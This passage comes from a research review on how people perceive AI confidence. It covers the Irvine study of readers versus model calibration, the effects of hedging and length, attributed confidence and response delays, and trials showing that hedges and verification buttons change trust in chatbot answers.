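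### How readers compared with the model

The table gives scores for each model's internal confidence and for the people who read its answers. "Default" means the model wrote its explanation without instructions about certainty. "Matched" means the explanation's wording followed the model's internal confidence, by a rule explained below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the selected questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
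| AUC, internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers, default | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers, matched | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE, internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers, default | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers, matched | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Readers of the default explanations were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o.

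The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap was small because the ECEs were similar, at 0.165 for readers' confidence and 0.141 for the model's internal confidence. These came from different mistakes, so the small gap doesn't mean that the two roughly agreed. The supplement also reports an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each excess by the bin's confidence. It was 0.008 for GPT-4o's internal confidence, so the model's error was probably almost all underconfidence. For readers it was 0.084, which suggests that they were too confident in some bins and not confident enough in others.

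The researchers calculated AUC for each participant and averaged the results, but they calculated ECE from everyone's ratings together because one participant's 40 ratings are too few to fill the bins. Pooling can hide individual errors. If two people each give 80% confidence to the same number of answers, and the answers are all correct for one person but only 60% correct for the other, their pooled ratings are perfectly calibrated.

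Participants who thought they knew a topic well were hardly better at judging answers about it. In the first version's GPT-3.5 experiments, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.573, compared with 0.538 for the rest. A statistical test found no evidence of a real difference, and the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical.

### The effects of certainty wording and length

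In a second experiment, the researchers had the models explain the same answers in nine styles, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long ones gave full reasons, the short ones used as few words as possible, and the shortest gave only the statement of certainty and the answer. Each participant saw any given question in only one style, and each question appeared in every style about equally often.

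Participants' confidence depended strongly on how certain the explanation sounded. In the first version of the study, it averaged 0.77 for GPT-3.5's default explanations and 0.75 for PaLM2's, but 0.52 and 0.48 when the explanations began with "I am not sure". By default, then, readers treated explanations without hedges as a sign that the answer was probably right.

Some of this effect came from changes in the reasoning. The researchers asked the models to explain why they were not sure, and the models gave reasons to doubt the answer. For a physics question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation of answer A ended with "The correct answer is [D]". Readers would trust answer A less after seeing that, regardless of the opening words.

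A third experiment, with 81 participants, partly addressed this problem. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, which left most of the reasoning intact in the published examples. After the researchers applied their matching rule, the readers' AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, close to the results of the second experiment. How certain an explanation sounds therefore seems to matter even when its reasoning hardly changes.

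Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had set the length without regard to whether the answer was right, so length itself was no guide to correctness. The extra text could still have helped if its reasons had exposed mistakes, as they could have in the iron nitrate example.

The effect of explanation length is less clear. The first version compared only long and short explanations. For GPT-3.5, these averaged 770 and 227 characters, and the study found no effect of length on confidence. For PaLM2, length raised confidence only when the wording was least certain. The final version added the answers with no explanation, so part of its length effect may come from having any explanation, rather than a longer one.

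### Matching the wording to internal confidence

In the second experiment, "I am sure" appeared as often with wrong answers as with right ones, so the certainty wording was no guide to correctness. The researchers wanted to know what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, so they used a rule with two thresholds. The model should write "I am not sure" if its internal confidence $p$ is at or below $\theta_1$, "I am somewhat sure" if $p$ is above $\theta_1$ but no higher than $\theta_2$, and "I am sure" if $p$ is above $\theta_2$. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.46 would get "I am not sure".

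The researchers simulated this rule by filtering the ratings they already had, instead of running an experiment that used it. For the answer at 0.46, they kept the ratings from participants who had happened to see "I am not sure" and discarded the ratings for the other two openings. They did this for every question and scored the remaining ratings, about a third of the total.

The filtered ratings were better than the default ones on both measures. For GPT-3.5, the readers' AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694, closing about 65% of the discrimination gap. The rule closed about 35% of the gap for PaLM2 and about half of it for GPT-4o. The calibration gap fell from 0.16 to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.14 to 0.07 for PaLM2. GPT-4o's readers ended up better calibrated than its internal confidence, with an ECE of 0.111 against 0.141. This is possible because the wording indicated which answers were more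 doubtful, but the readers chose the numbers themselves.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and ECE, then reported the scores on the same ratings. In their supplement, the readers' AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203 when averaged over all the thresholds tried, so a little over half of the improvement remained. That average includes some poor thresholds, so a sensible pair fixed in advance would probably do better than the average and a little worse than the best.

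A live test could also show effects that the filtered ratings can't, because people would see the wording used consistently. The participants had seen "I am sure" attached to answers at random, and those who caught a few confident mistakes may have started to ignore it. Users of a system that followed the rule would have more reason to rely on the wording if they found out which answers were right, but they might also stop noticing a phrase that opens every reply.

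### Why readers' own answers did not improve

Although readers could judge the matched answers better, the answers they chose for themselves became no more accurate. This follows largely from the task. Suppose a participant knows nothing about a multiple-choice question except that the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right. Keeping it succeeds with probability $p$. If they reject it and guess among the other three options, they succeed with probability $(1-p)/3$. Rejecting it is better only if

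$$\frac{1-p}{3} > p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{1}{4}$$

The model's internal confidence in the most probable of four options can't fall below 25%, so even if participants could see a perfectly calibrated internal confidence, it would never give them a reason to switch. At an internal confidence of 0.46, keeping the answer succeeds 46% of the time and guessing among the other three succeeds 18% of the time. A participant who reads "I am not sure" is right to doubt the answer but doesn't learn which other answer to choose.

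Participants rarely knew enough to improve on the model's answers. In the first version, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 32% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 45% of the time. Random switching would have been right about 18% of the time, so they did know something, but they would have done better to keep the model's answer. Losing 13 points on the 18% of questions where they switched lowered their overall accuracy by about 2 points. This roughly accounts for the gap between participants and GPT-3.5 (50% against 52%) and for part of the gap with PaLM2 (46% against 50%).

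The trivia questions listed no alternative answers, so a participant who doubted GPT-4o's answer had to remember the right one. None of the experiments let participants act on doubt in a more useful way, such as by looking the answer up or leaving the question blank. We can therefore learn little from the result about how useful better-calibrated confidence would be to someone who can check.

### Do people overestimate AI?

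UC Irvine (2025) said in its announcement of the study that people "generally overestimate the accuracy" of what language models write, and the averages seem to support this. Readers of the default explanations had an average confidence of 77% in GPT-3.5's answers, of which 55% were right, and 75% in PaLM2's answers, of which 50% were right. Their confidence was therefore 22 and 25 points too high.

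The researchers selected the questions so that the model's internal confidence was low about as often as it was high. Models are less accurate when their internal confidence is low, so this selection can make accuracy lower than users would normally see. Readers had no way of knowing that the set contained more doubtful answers than usual.

An invented example shows how this affects the scores. A model's internal confidence in each answer is either 0.8 or 0.3, and it is perfectly calibrated at both levels. On the whole benchmark, 80% of its answers are at 0.8, so it gets 70% of the questions right. A researcher draws a sample with half the answers at each level, and accuracy in the sample is 55%. One reader, who knows the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark but can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, gives each answer a 70% chance of being right.

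| | Whole benchmark | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| ECE, internal confidence | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, reader | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUC, internal confidence | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AUC, reader | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model and the reader are both perfectly calibrated on the whole benchmark, but on the balanced sample the reader appears overconfident by 15 points, entirely because of how the researcher chose the questions. The model's ECE stays at zero, because drawing more answers from the 0.3 level doesn't change how often those answers are right. Balancing by the model's confidence has therefore created a calibration gap of 0.15.

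How much this explains the Irvine results depends on the model. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full MMLU set right, 8 points more than on the selected questions, so sampling could explain about 8 of its readers' 22 points of overconfidence. For PaLM2 it explains almost nothing, because accuracy was 51% on the full set and 50% on the selection. Readers' 75% confidence in its answers was too high by either measure. The comparison is rough, because the full benchmark covers 57 subjects and the experiments only ten topics, but sampling alone clearly can't account for readers' overconfidence in PaLM2.

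GPT-4o was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions from which the researchers drew their sample, but on only 63% of the selected questions. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, which was 0.165 for GPT-4o's readers, so their average confidence was at most about 80%, below the model's accuracy on the full 5,000. These readers may have expected too little of GPT-4o on ordinary trivia, even if they expected too much of it on the selected questions. The experiments therefore support the claim of overestimation well for PaLM2, partly for GPT-3.5, and hardly at all for GPT-4o, the newest of the three models.

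The objection mostly doesn't apply to the discrimination gap. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change just because a reader rates every answer too high by the same amount or because more of the answers are right. The invented reader has an AUC of 0.50 on both sets because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Optimism about the model couldn't by itself produce that score in a reader who could tell them apart.

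Sampling can still affect AUC by changing the mix of easy and hard questions, as it does for the model in the example. The real models' AUCs on the full sets were 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o, so selection changed them by 0.07 at most. The readers' AUC on the full sets is unknown, but it would have to be at least 0.12 higher than on the selected questions to match any of the models. For GPT-4o, the gap between model and readers could be larger on the full sets, because the model's AUC is higher there.

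The printed AUC formula has no term for ties, which could also matter. Steyvers and colleagues probably did give ties half credit in their calculation. They describe the score as a Mann–Whitney statistic, which normally counts ties as half, and they treat 0.5 as guessing, which is correct only if ties get that credit. If they gave ties no credit, and 20% of the readers' pairs were ties, an AUC reported as 0.59 should be 0.69.

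### Newer models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the closest test with a newer model, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

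The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the rates Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
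|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

When half the answers are right and people only say yes or no, the share of correct judgments equals the AUC. These readers therefore had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.60, about the same as the Irvine readers or slightly worse. A yes-or-no judgment carries less information than a percentage, so their AUC might have been a little higher if they had given percentages.

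R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2, and it led to the same share of correct judgments as the arguments for and against. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the full reasoning merely persuaded them. With about 200 judgments per group, even the difference between 54% and 60% could be chance. The study does show that readers judged R1's answers poorly in all five formats. It didn't measure R1's internal confidence, so we can't tell from it how much better the model would have done.

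Readers who can work through the problem themselves do much better. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates, first tested for the necessary skills, judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students judged 84% correctly when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's working. With so few people, that difference means little, but both figures are far above the Irvine readers' results. An AUC near 0.6 is therefore typical of people judging answers outside their knowledge, and shouldn't be taken as a general limit on human judgment.

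More accurate models don't seem to write explanations that make their errors easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested this with seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, using three smaller language models as judges instead of people. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This may be because a strong model makes its few mistakes on harder problems, where errors are difficult to find however the model explains its answer.

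Zhu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared training stages. They looked at wrong answers to arithmetic problems from one small model, Tulu 3.1, that the judges had accepted without seeing the working. Once the judges saw the working, they rejected 72% of such answers from the model before its training on human preferences, but only 60% afterwards. Adding calibrated statements of confidence didn't help the judges, which seems to conflict with the Irvine rule. But the judges were language models, which may respond to such statements differently from people, so this is weak evidence against the rule.

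Explanations also raised confidence more than accuracy in a different task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

The gap in discrimination between readers and models also depends on the model, and newer models vary widely. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) scored the confidence of 33 recent models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. AUC was 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.649 for GPT-5.4 and 0.582 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. If readers still scored 0.59, they would trail Opus 4.6 by 0.22 and GPT-5.4 by 0.06, and would be about level with GPT-5.4 nano. These scores appear to come from stated confidence, whereas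 the Irvine team used internal confidence, so we can't tell from them whether the original gap has grown or shrunk. Finding out would require measuring a current model's internal confidence and having people rate the same answers.

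## How sure people think an AI is when it gives no sign of doubt

Most chatbot answers come without a percentage or a hedge, so readers have to guess how sure the AI is from other things, such as its speed, its manner or what they already believe about AI. Colombatto and Fleming studied these guesses in seven experiments, first circulated under the title *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*. They found that observers attributed more confidence to AI agents than to humans who behaved in exactly the same way.

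### The same choices from a person and a machine

Participants watched an agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed in each one. After exclusions, the seven experiments had 113, 109, 56, 59, 52, 60 and 57 participants. The last five samples are small, but the main result recurred across several versions of the task. Colombatto and Fleming also preregistered all seven experiments, which limits their freedom to pick favourable analyses afterwards.

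Observers' ratings of an agent's confidence varied with the difficulty of the choice, the agent's accuracy and its response time. According to *The Confidence Trap*, an article on the technology site HotHardware, participants thought agents were more confident when they responded quickly or seemed to find the choice easy.

These cues would normally make it hard to tell whether people also hold a general belief about AI. A real AI system might answer faster than a person and make fewer mistakes, which would give observers good reason to rate it as more confident. If the AI and the person behave identically, observers no longer have that reason. Suppose a person and a robot each take 1.2 seconds to pick the correct one of two similar images, and observers rate the person's confidence at 70 and the robot's at 78 (invented figures). Because the difficulty, accuracy and response time were the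 same for both, the extra 8 points must come from what observers already believed about people and machines.

Observers may rate robots as more confident than people because they expect machines to be surer in general and add a little to every robot's rating. Or they may read the same cue differently, taking a 1.2-second pause as hesitation in a person but as normal processing in a robot. The effect persisted when the agents' pattern of behaviour changed, which fits a general expectation somewhat better, but how people read pauses could still contribute.

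The effect was robust for visual choices and general knowledge, but smaller when the agents had to categorise emotions. A belief about what machines are good at explains this difference better than an assumption that machines never feel doubt, which shouldn't depend much on the kind of decision. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, call part of this belief the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, describes a study in which 291 Americans trusted AI fact-checkers more to scan posts for warning signs and human fact-checkers more to piece together evidence.

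Judging emotions differs from the other tasks in many ways, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. Colombatto and Fleming therefore also manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' capabilities and found that the extra confidence people attributed to AI depended on those beliefs. This is their best evidence for the explanation because they changed the beliefs directly instead of inferring them from the task.

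### Whether the higher rating is a mistake

The effect is a difference between observers' ratings of the AI's confidence and their ratings of the person's. Calling it an illusion implies that observers are wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show that either rating is wrong. Observers could be overestimating the AI's confidence, underestimating the person's, or judging both correctly if AIs and people really do differ in confidence.

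An observer who expects AI to be more accurate should also interpret identical behaviour differently. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fast answer is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fast})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the observer believes that people get 70% of these choices right and AI systems 85%, and that a fast response is twice as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. After a fast response, the odds of a right answer are 70/30 × 2 for the person, or a probability of 82%, and 85/15 × 2 for the AI, or 92%. The observer has reasoned correctly in both cases, and the 10-point difference is justified if the starting figures are.

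The manipulation showed that beliefs about ability cause the effect, but not whether the beliefs people normally hold are true. That depends on the task. In the study by Kim and colleagues, frontier models outperformed young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits, so a higher starting figure for such models would be reasonable on that task. The same assumption would have been badly wrong in the drawing task that Bittel describes, where Gemini recognised almost nothing.

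A higher starting estimate for the AI becomes harder to defend the longer the observer watches. Suppose an observer initially expects a person to be right 70% of the time and an AI 85%, and gives each estimate as much weight as 20 observed choices. If each then gets 28 of 40 choices right, the estimate for the person stays at 70%, while the estimate for the AI falls to (17 + 28)/60, or 75%. Two-thirds of the original difference should therefore disappear. If observers could tell which choices were right and still rated the AI just as far above the person at the end, they would be ignoring evidence. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the difference shrinks from the early choices to the late ones.

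High accuracy also may not imply high confidence. Models' average confidence often differs from their accuracy, so a model that is right 85% of the time may not be 85% confident on average. In Lee's test with handwritten answers, for example, someone who correctly expected high accuracy from Claude Fable 5 and assumed its confidence would match would have greatly overestimated its stated confidence. A belief in AI's superior accuracy can therefore more easily justify being confident in an AI's answers than assuming that the AI is confident in them.

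The experiments show that people treat AI and human agents differently for reasons unrelated to the agents' behavior, but they don't show that people should rate them the same. The practical risk is that the beliefs behind these ratings can be wrong. Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian account of the research, reports that participants attributed more confidence to agents they thought more capable, even when that belief was unjustified. An advertisement that exaggerates a system's ability could therefore make the same answers seem more confident.

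### Fast answers from people and from chatbots

How quickly people respond is a reasonable guide to how confident they are. In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* (2020), observers watched another person make decisions and guessed how confident that person was. People responded faster when they were more confident, and observers guessed higher confidence when responses were faster. The guesses still tracked the other person's confidence after the analysis accounted for response times, so speed was not the only useful cue.

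A chatbot's speed depends on many things besides confidence. Long answers take longer to write, every reply is slower when the provider is busy, and reasoning models take extra time to work through a problem. On LifeEval, the reasoning models were better calibrated than the faster chat models. Taking a quick answer as a sign of confidence works with people, but it may not work with a chatbot.

People don't seem to apply the rule consistently to chatbots, though. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. They randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear, and the text then arrived at the same pace for everyone. Participants with the 2-second delay rated the answers as less thoughtful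 than participants with longer delays did. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation, though the long waits made some frustrated or worried about reliability.

Someone who watches a chatbot pause for 9 seconds might conclude that it is less sure but more likely to be right, because it took time to think. Tan and colleagues' result shows that a slower answer can make a better impression, but they didn't ask participants how confident they thought the AI was, so it doesn't contradict Colombatto and Fleming's result.

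How people interpret a delay may depend on how difficult the task seems. For example, they may take a pause as a sign of care before career advice but as a sign of a fault before a simple sum. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged algorithms' predictions to be less accurate when they came slowly. People assume that prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for the extra effort.

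Chen and colleagues studied votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed a stored one almost instantly. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

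This is strong evidence that delivery affects how people judge an answer, because the text was the same and the site chose the delivery at random. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the instant answers also didn't appear gradually. Among answers that appeared gradually, those slowed by a busy provider won no more often than the others, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. So watching the answer appear seems to matter more than how long it takes. Visitors also saw two answers side by side, which may have made an instant one look odder than it would in an ordinary chat.

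### From seeming sure to being trusted

Colombatto and Fleming measured only how sure the agents seemed, but news reports extended the result to accuracy. HotHardware's headline says that people "overestimate the accuracy of smooth-talking AI", and Ракурс's says they overestimate the reliability of AI answers. The experiments don't show how much people's own confidence in an AI rises when they think it is surer of its answers, or whether they then act on more of them.

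*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in the AI and their reliance on it, but not how confident they thought the AI was. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Before each plan, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in the AI's information for planning that event. Among the 200 people who could choose whether to get advice from ChatGPT, higher ratings went with more requests for advice. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in the AI.

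That confidence was partly misplaced, because the researchers had deliberately removed an important planning step from each version of the advice. They measured reliance by how closely a participant's plan resembled the AI's text. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A fluent and detailed answer can therefore raise confidence in the AI even when the answer has a serious gap. The Irvine experiments found a similar effect for longer explanations.

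A cue can also change people's impressions of an AI without changing how much they rely on it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the delay changed how thoughtful the answers seemed but had no detectable effect on how people used the chatbot, including how often they entered new prompts. Researchers therefore have to measure impressions and reliance separately.

### Friendly answers and false health advice

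An experiment at Penn State tested whether a chatbot's manner can raise trust in wrong answers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list, received a false answer, and rated how credible the chatbot was. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

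Participants who used a highly conversational version of the chatbot found the false information more credible than those who used a less conversational one. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help* reports that the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its answers out gradually, while the other replied instantly and impersonally. The experiment therefore tested several differences together. Given the compar:IA results, the gradual typing alone might account for some of the effect.

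Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to people being less likely to think of a conversational chatbot as a machine that can't make subjective judgments. Their earlier conference abstract on the same experiment emphasised the feeling of being in the presence of another person. Both explanations could be true, but the change of emphasis suggests that the effect is better established than its cause.

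Liao and Sundar's finding appears to conflict with that of Colombatto and Fleming, whose participants attributed more confidence to an agent because it was a machine. The kind of task may explain the difference. People expect machines to be good at comparing images, but they may expect health advice to need human judgment, in which case a chatbot would gain credibility by seeming less mechanical. The studies also measured different things, since Liao and Sundar's participants rated the chatbot's credibility rather than how sure it was.

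The experiment also tested four approaches to checking the answer. Some participants had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, and a final group could choose whether to click it, which nearly half did. Clicking the button lowered trust, but seeing the warning icon or leaving the button unclicked did not.

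People who choose to check may already be more suspicious than those who don't, so their lower trust isn't necessarily an effect of checking. The required check avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to click the button. Their trust probably dropped because of what they saw, rather than because they became more cautious in general. The button showed them whether evidence supported the answer, which gave them good reason to trust a false answer less.

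Because every answer in the experiment was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A tool that made people doubt everything would have scored as well as one that helped them find errors. Distinguishing the two would have required some true answers, because a useful tool would lower trust in false answers without lowering trust in true ones.

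## Hedged wording and confidence displays: effects on belief and reliance

A chatbot can also show how uncertain an answer is by hedging, giving a percentage or colouring the doubtful words. Like a tool for checking answers, such a signal is useful only if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. In three experiments, with 404, 192 and 5,151 participants, these signals often changed people's confidence but did little to help them choose which answers to accept.

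### What readers take a hedge to mean

Readers attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects figures from several decades of research. In one study, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average, and in another, the middle half of answers ran from 55% to 85%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, reports a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%.

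Part of the reason is that these words have no agreed numerical values. Readers also interpret a phrase using what they already believe about the event, giving it a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. The seriousness of the event matters too. "It's possible that you have a cold" therefore tends to sound more likely than "it's possible that you have malaria". Language models have a related bias, according to research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). They give a phrase a higher probability when it is attached to a statement they classify as true.

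People can interpret even an exact confidence percentage in different ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups with figures such as 85%. Some thought the figure was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during an interview.

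Small changes of wording can also affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates of 4% for answers that begin "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance, although the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be explained that way.

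### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024; not the Kim team that ran the portrait study) tested in *I'm Not Sure, But* whether hedges make people rely less on wrong answers. They gave 404 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked.

One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and changed them slightly. Four answers were right and four were wrong, so someone who always agreed with the AI would score 50%. One of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, chosen at random. One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones,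 such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

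The group without AI never saw its answers but matched them 58.4% of the time. Personal hedges lowered confidence in the AI by 0.29 points and agreement with it by 6 percentage points, and raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions that were about half as large, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't establish that personal wording works better. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was that people who saw personal hedges were less willing to use the system. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% for answers without a hedge to 70.9% for answers with one, while the personal hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

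The personal hedges may have affected how people treated the whole system. People in that group were right 75.7% of the time on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge, so most of the gain in accuracy appeared even on answers without a hedge. The groups may have differed by chance, but the participants' explanations suggest another reason. In the personal group, 21% blamed the uncertainty on limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Unlike a hard question, a limitation of the AI is a reason to doubt all its answers, including the unhedged ones.

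### Why more doubt need not mean better judgment

Kim and colleagues also split their results by whether the AI was right. The table shows the share of answers that people accepted, calculated from the accuracy rates in their paper.

| | Right answers accepted, no hedge | Right answers accepted, hedge | Wrong answers accepted, no hedge | Wrong answers accepted, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
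| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Even so, acceptance fell by 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones, so the personal hedge seems to have made people more selective.

The difference comes from the starting points. The odds of acceptance are the chance that people accept an answer divided by the chance that they reject it, and the same change in odds moves a percentage further when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 90%. The personal hedge multiplied these odds by 0.70 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, so people became about equally more cautious about both, and their ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed. The impersonal hedge multiplied the odds by 0.27 for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones, so on this measure it reduced acceptance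 of right answers more than wrong ones.

General caution still raised accuracy in this experiment, because the AI was wrong half the time. Suppose the AI's accuracy is $a$, and people accept a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so people's own accuracy is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If a hedge changes the acceptance rates by $\Delta r$ and $\Delta w$, accuracy changes by

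$$\Delta A = a\,\Delta r - (1-a)\,\Delta w$$

For the personal hedge, $\Delta r$ is −0.030 and $\Delta w$ is −0.084, so $\Delta A = 0.084 - 0.114a$. The hedge therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is 57%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random personal hedges would lower their accuracy by about 2 points and random impersonal ones by 9. The split was an exploratory analysis, so these limits are rough, but the gain in accuracy can't be assumed to carry over to a more accurate system.

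Hedges are more useful when they appear more often on wrong answers, as in the Irvine rule that matched wording to internal confidence. Take an invented model that hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If half its answers are right, a hedged answer has only a 25% chance of being right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge}) = \frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6} = 0.25$$

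A reader who reverses every hedged answer and keeps the rest will be right 70% of the time.

If the same model is right 90% of the time, a hedged answer has a 75% chance of being right and an unhedged one about 95%. The hedge should now lower the reader's confidence a lot. But as in the Irvine experiments, the reader still has no reason to switch to the opposite answer, which has only a 25% chance of being right.

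Hedges prompted some checking. When the AI hedged, people in both hedged groups less often said they had based their answer on it, and those in the personal group more often said they had searched the internet (34% against 23%). Checking can provide information that a random hedge lacks. Although hedges reduced the harm from a poor AI, the group without AI was still the most accurate. People in that group said they had searched for 93% of the questions, and they were faster than the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

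### Marking the answer, its reasoning or its words

A hedge at the start of a reply applies to the whole reply, although the model may have low confidence in only one of the facts. The University of Minnesota study by Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can see which parts of a reply are uncertain. Its 192 participants, nearly all graduates, judged eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, was again right on four and wrong on four.

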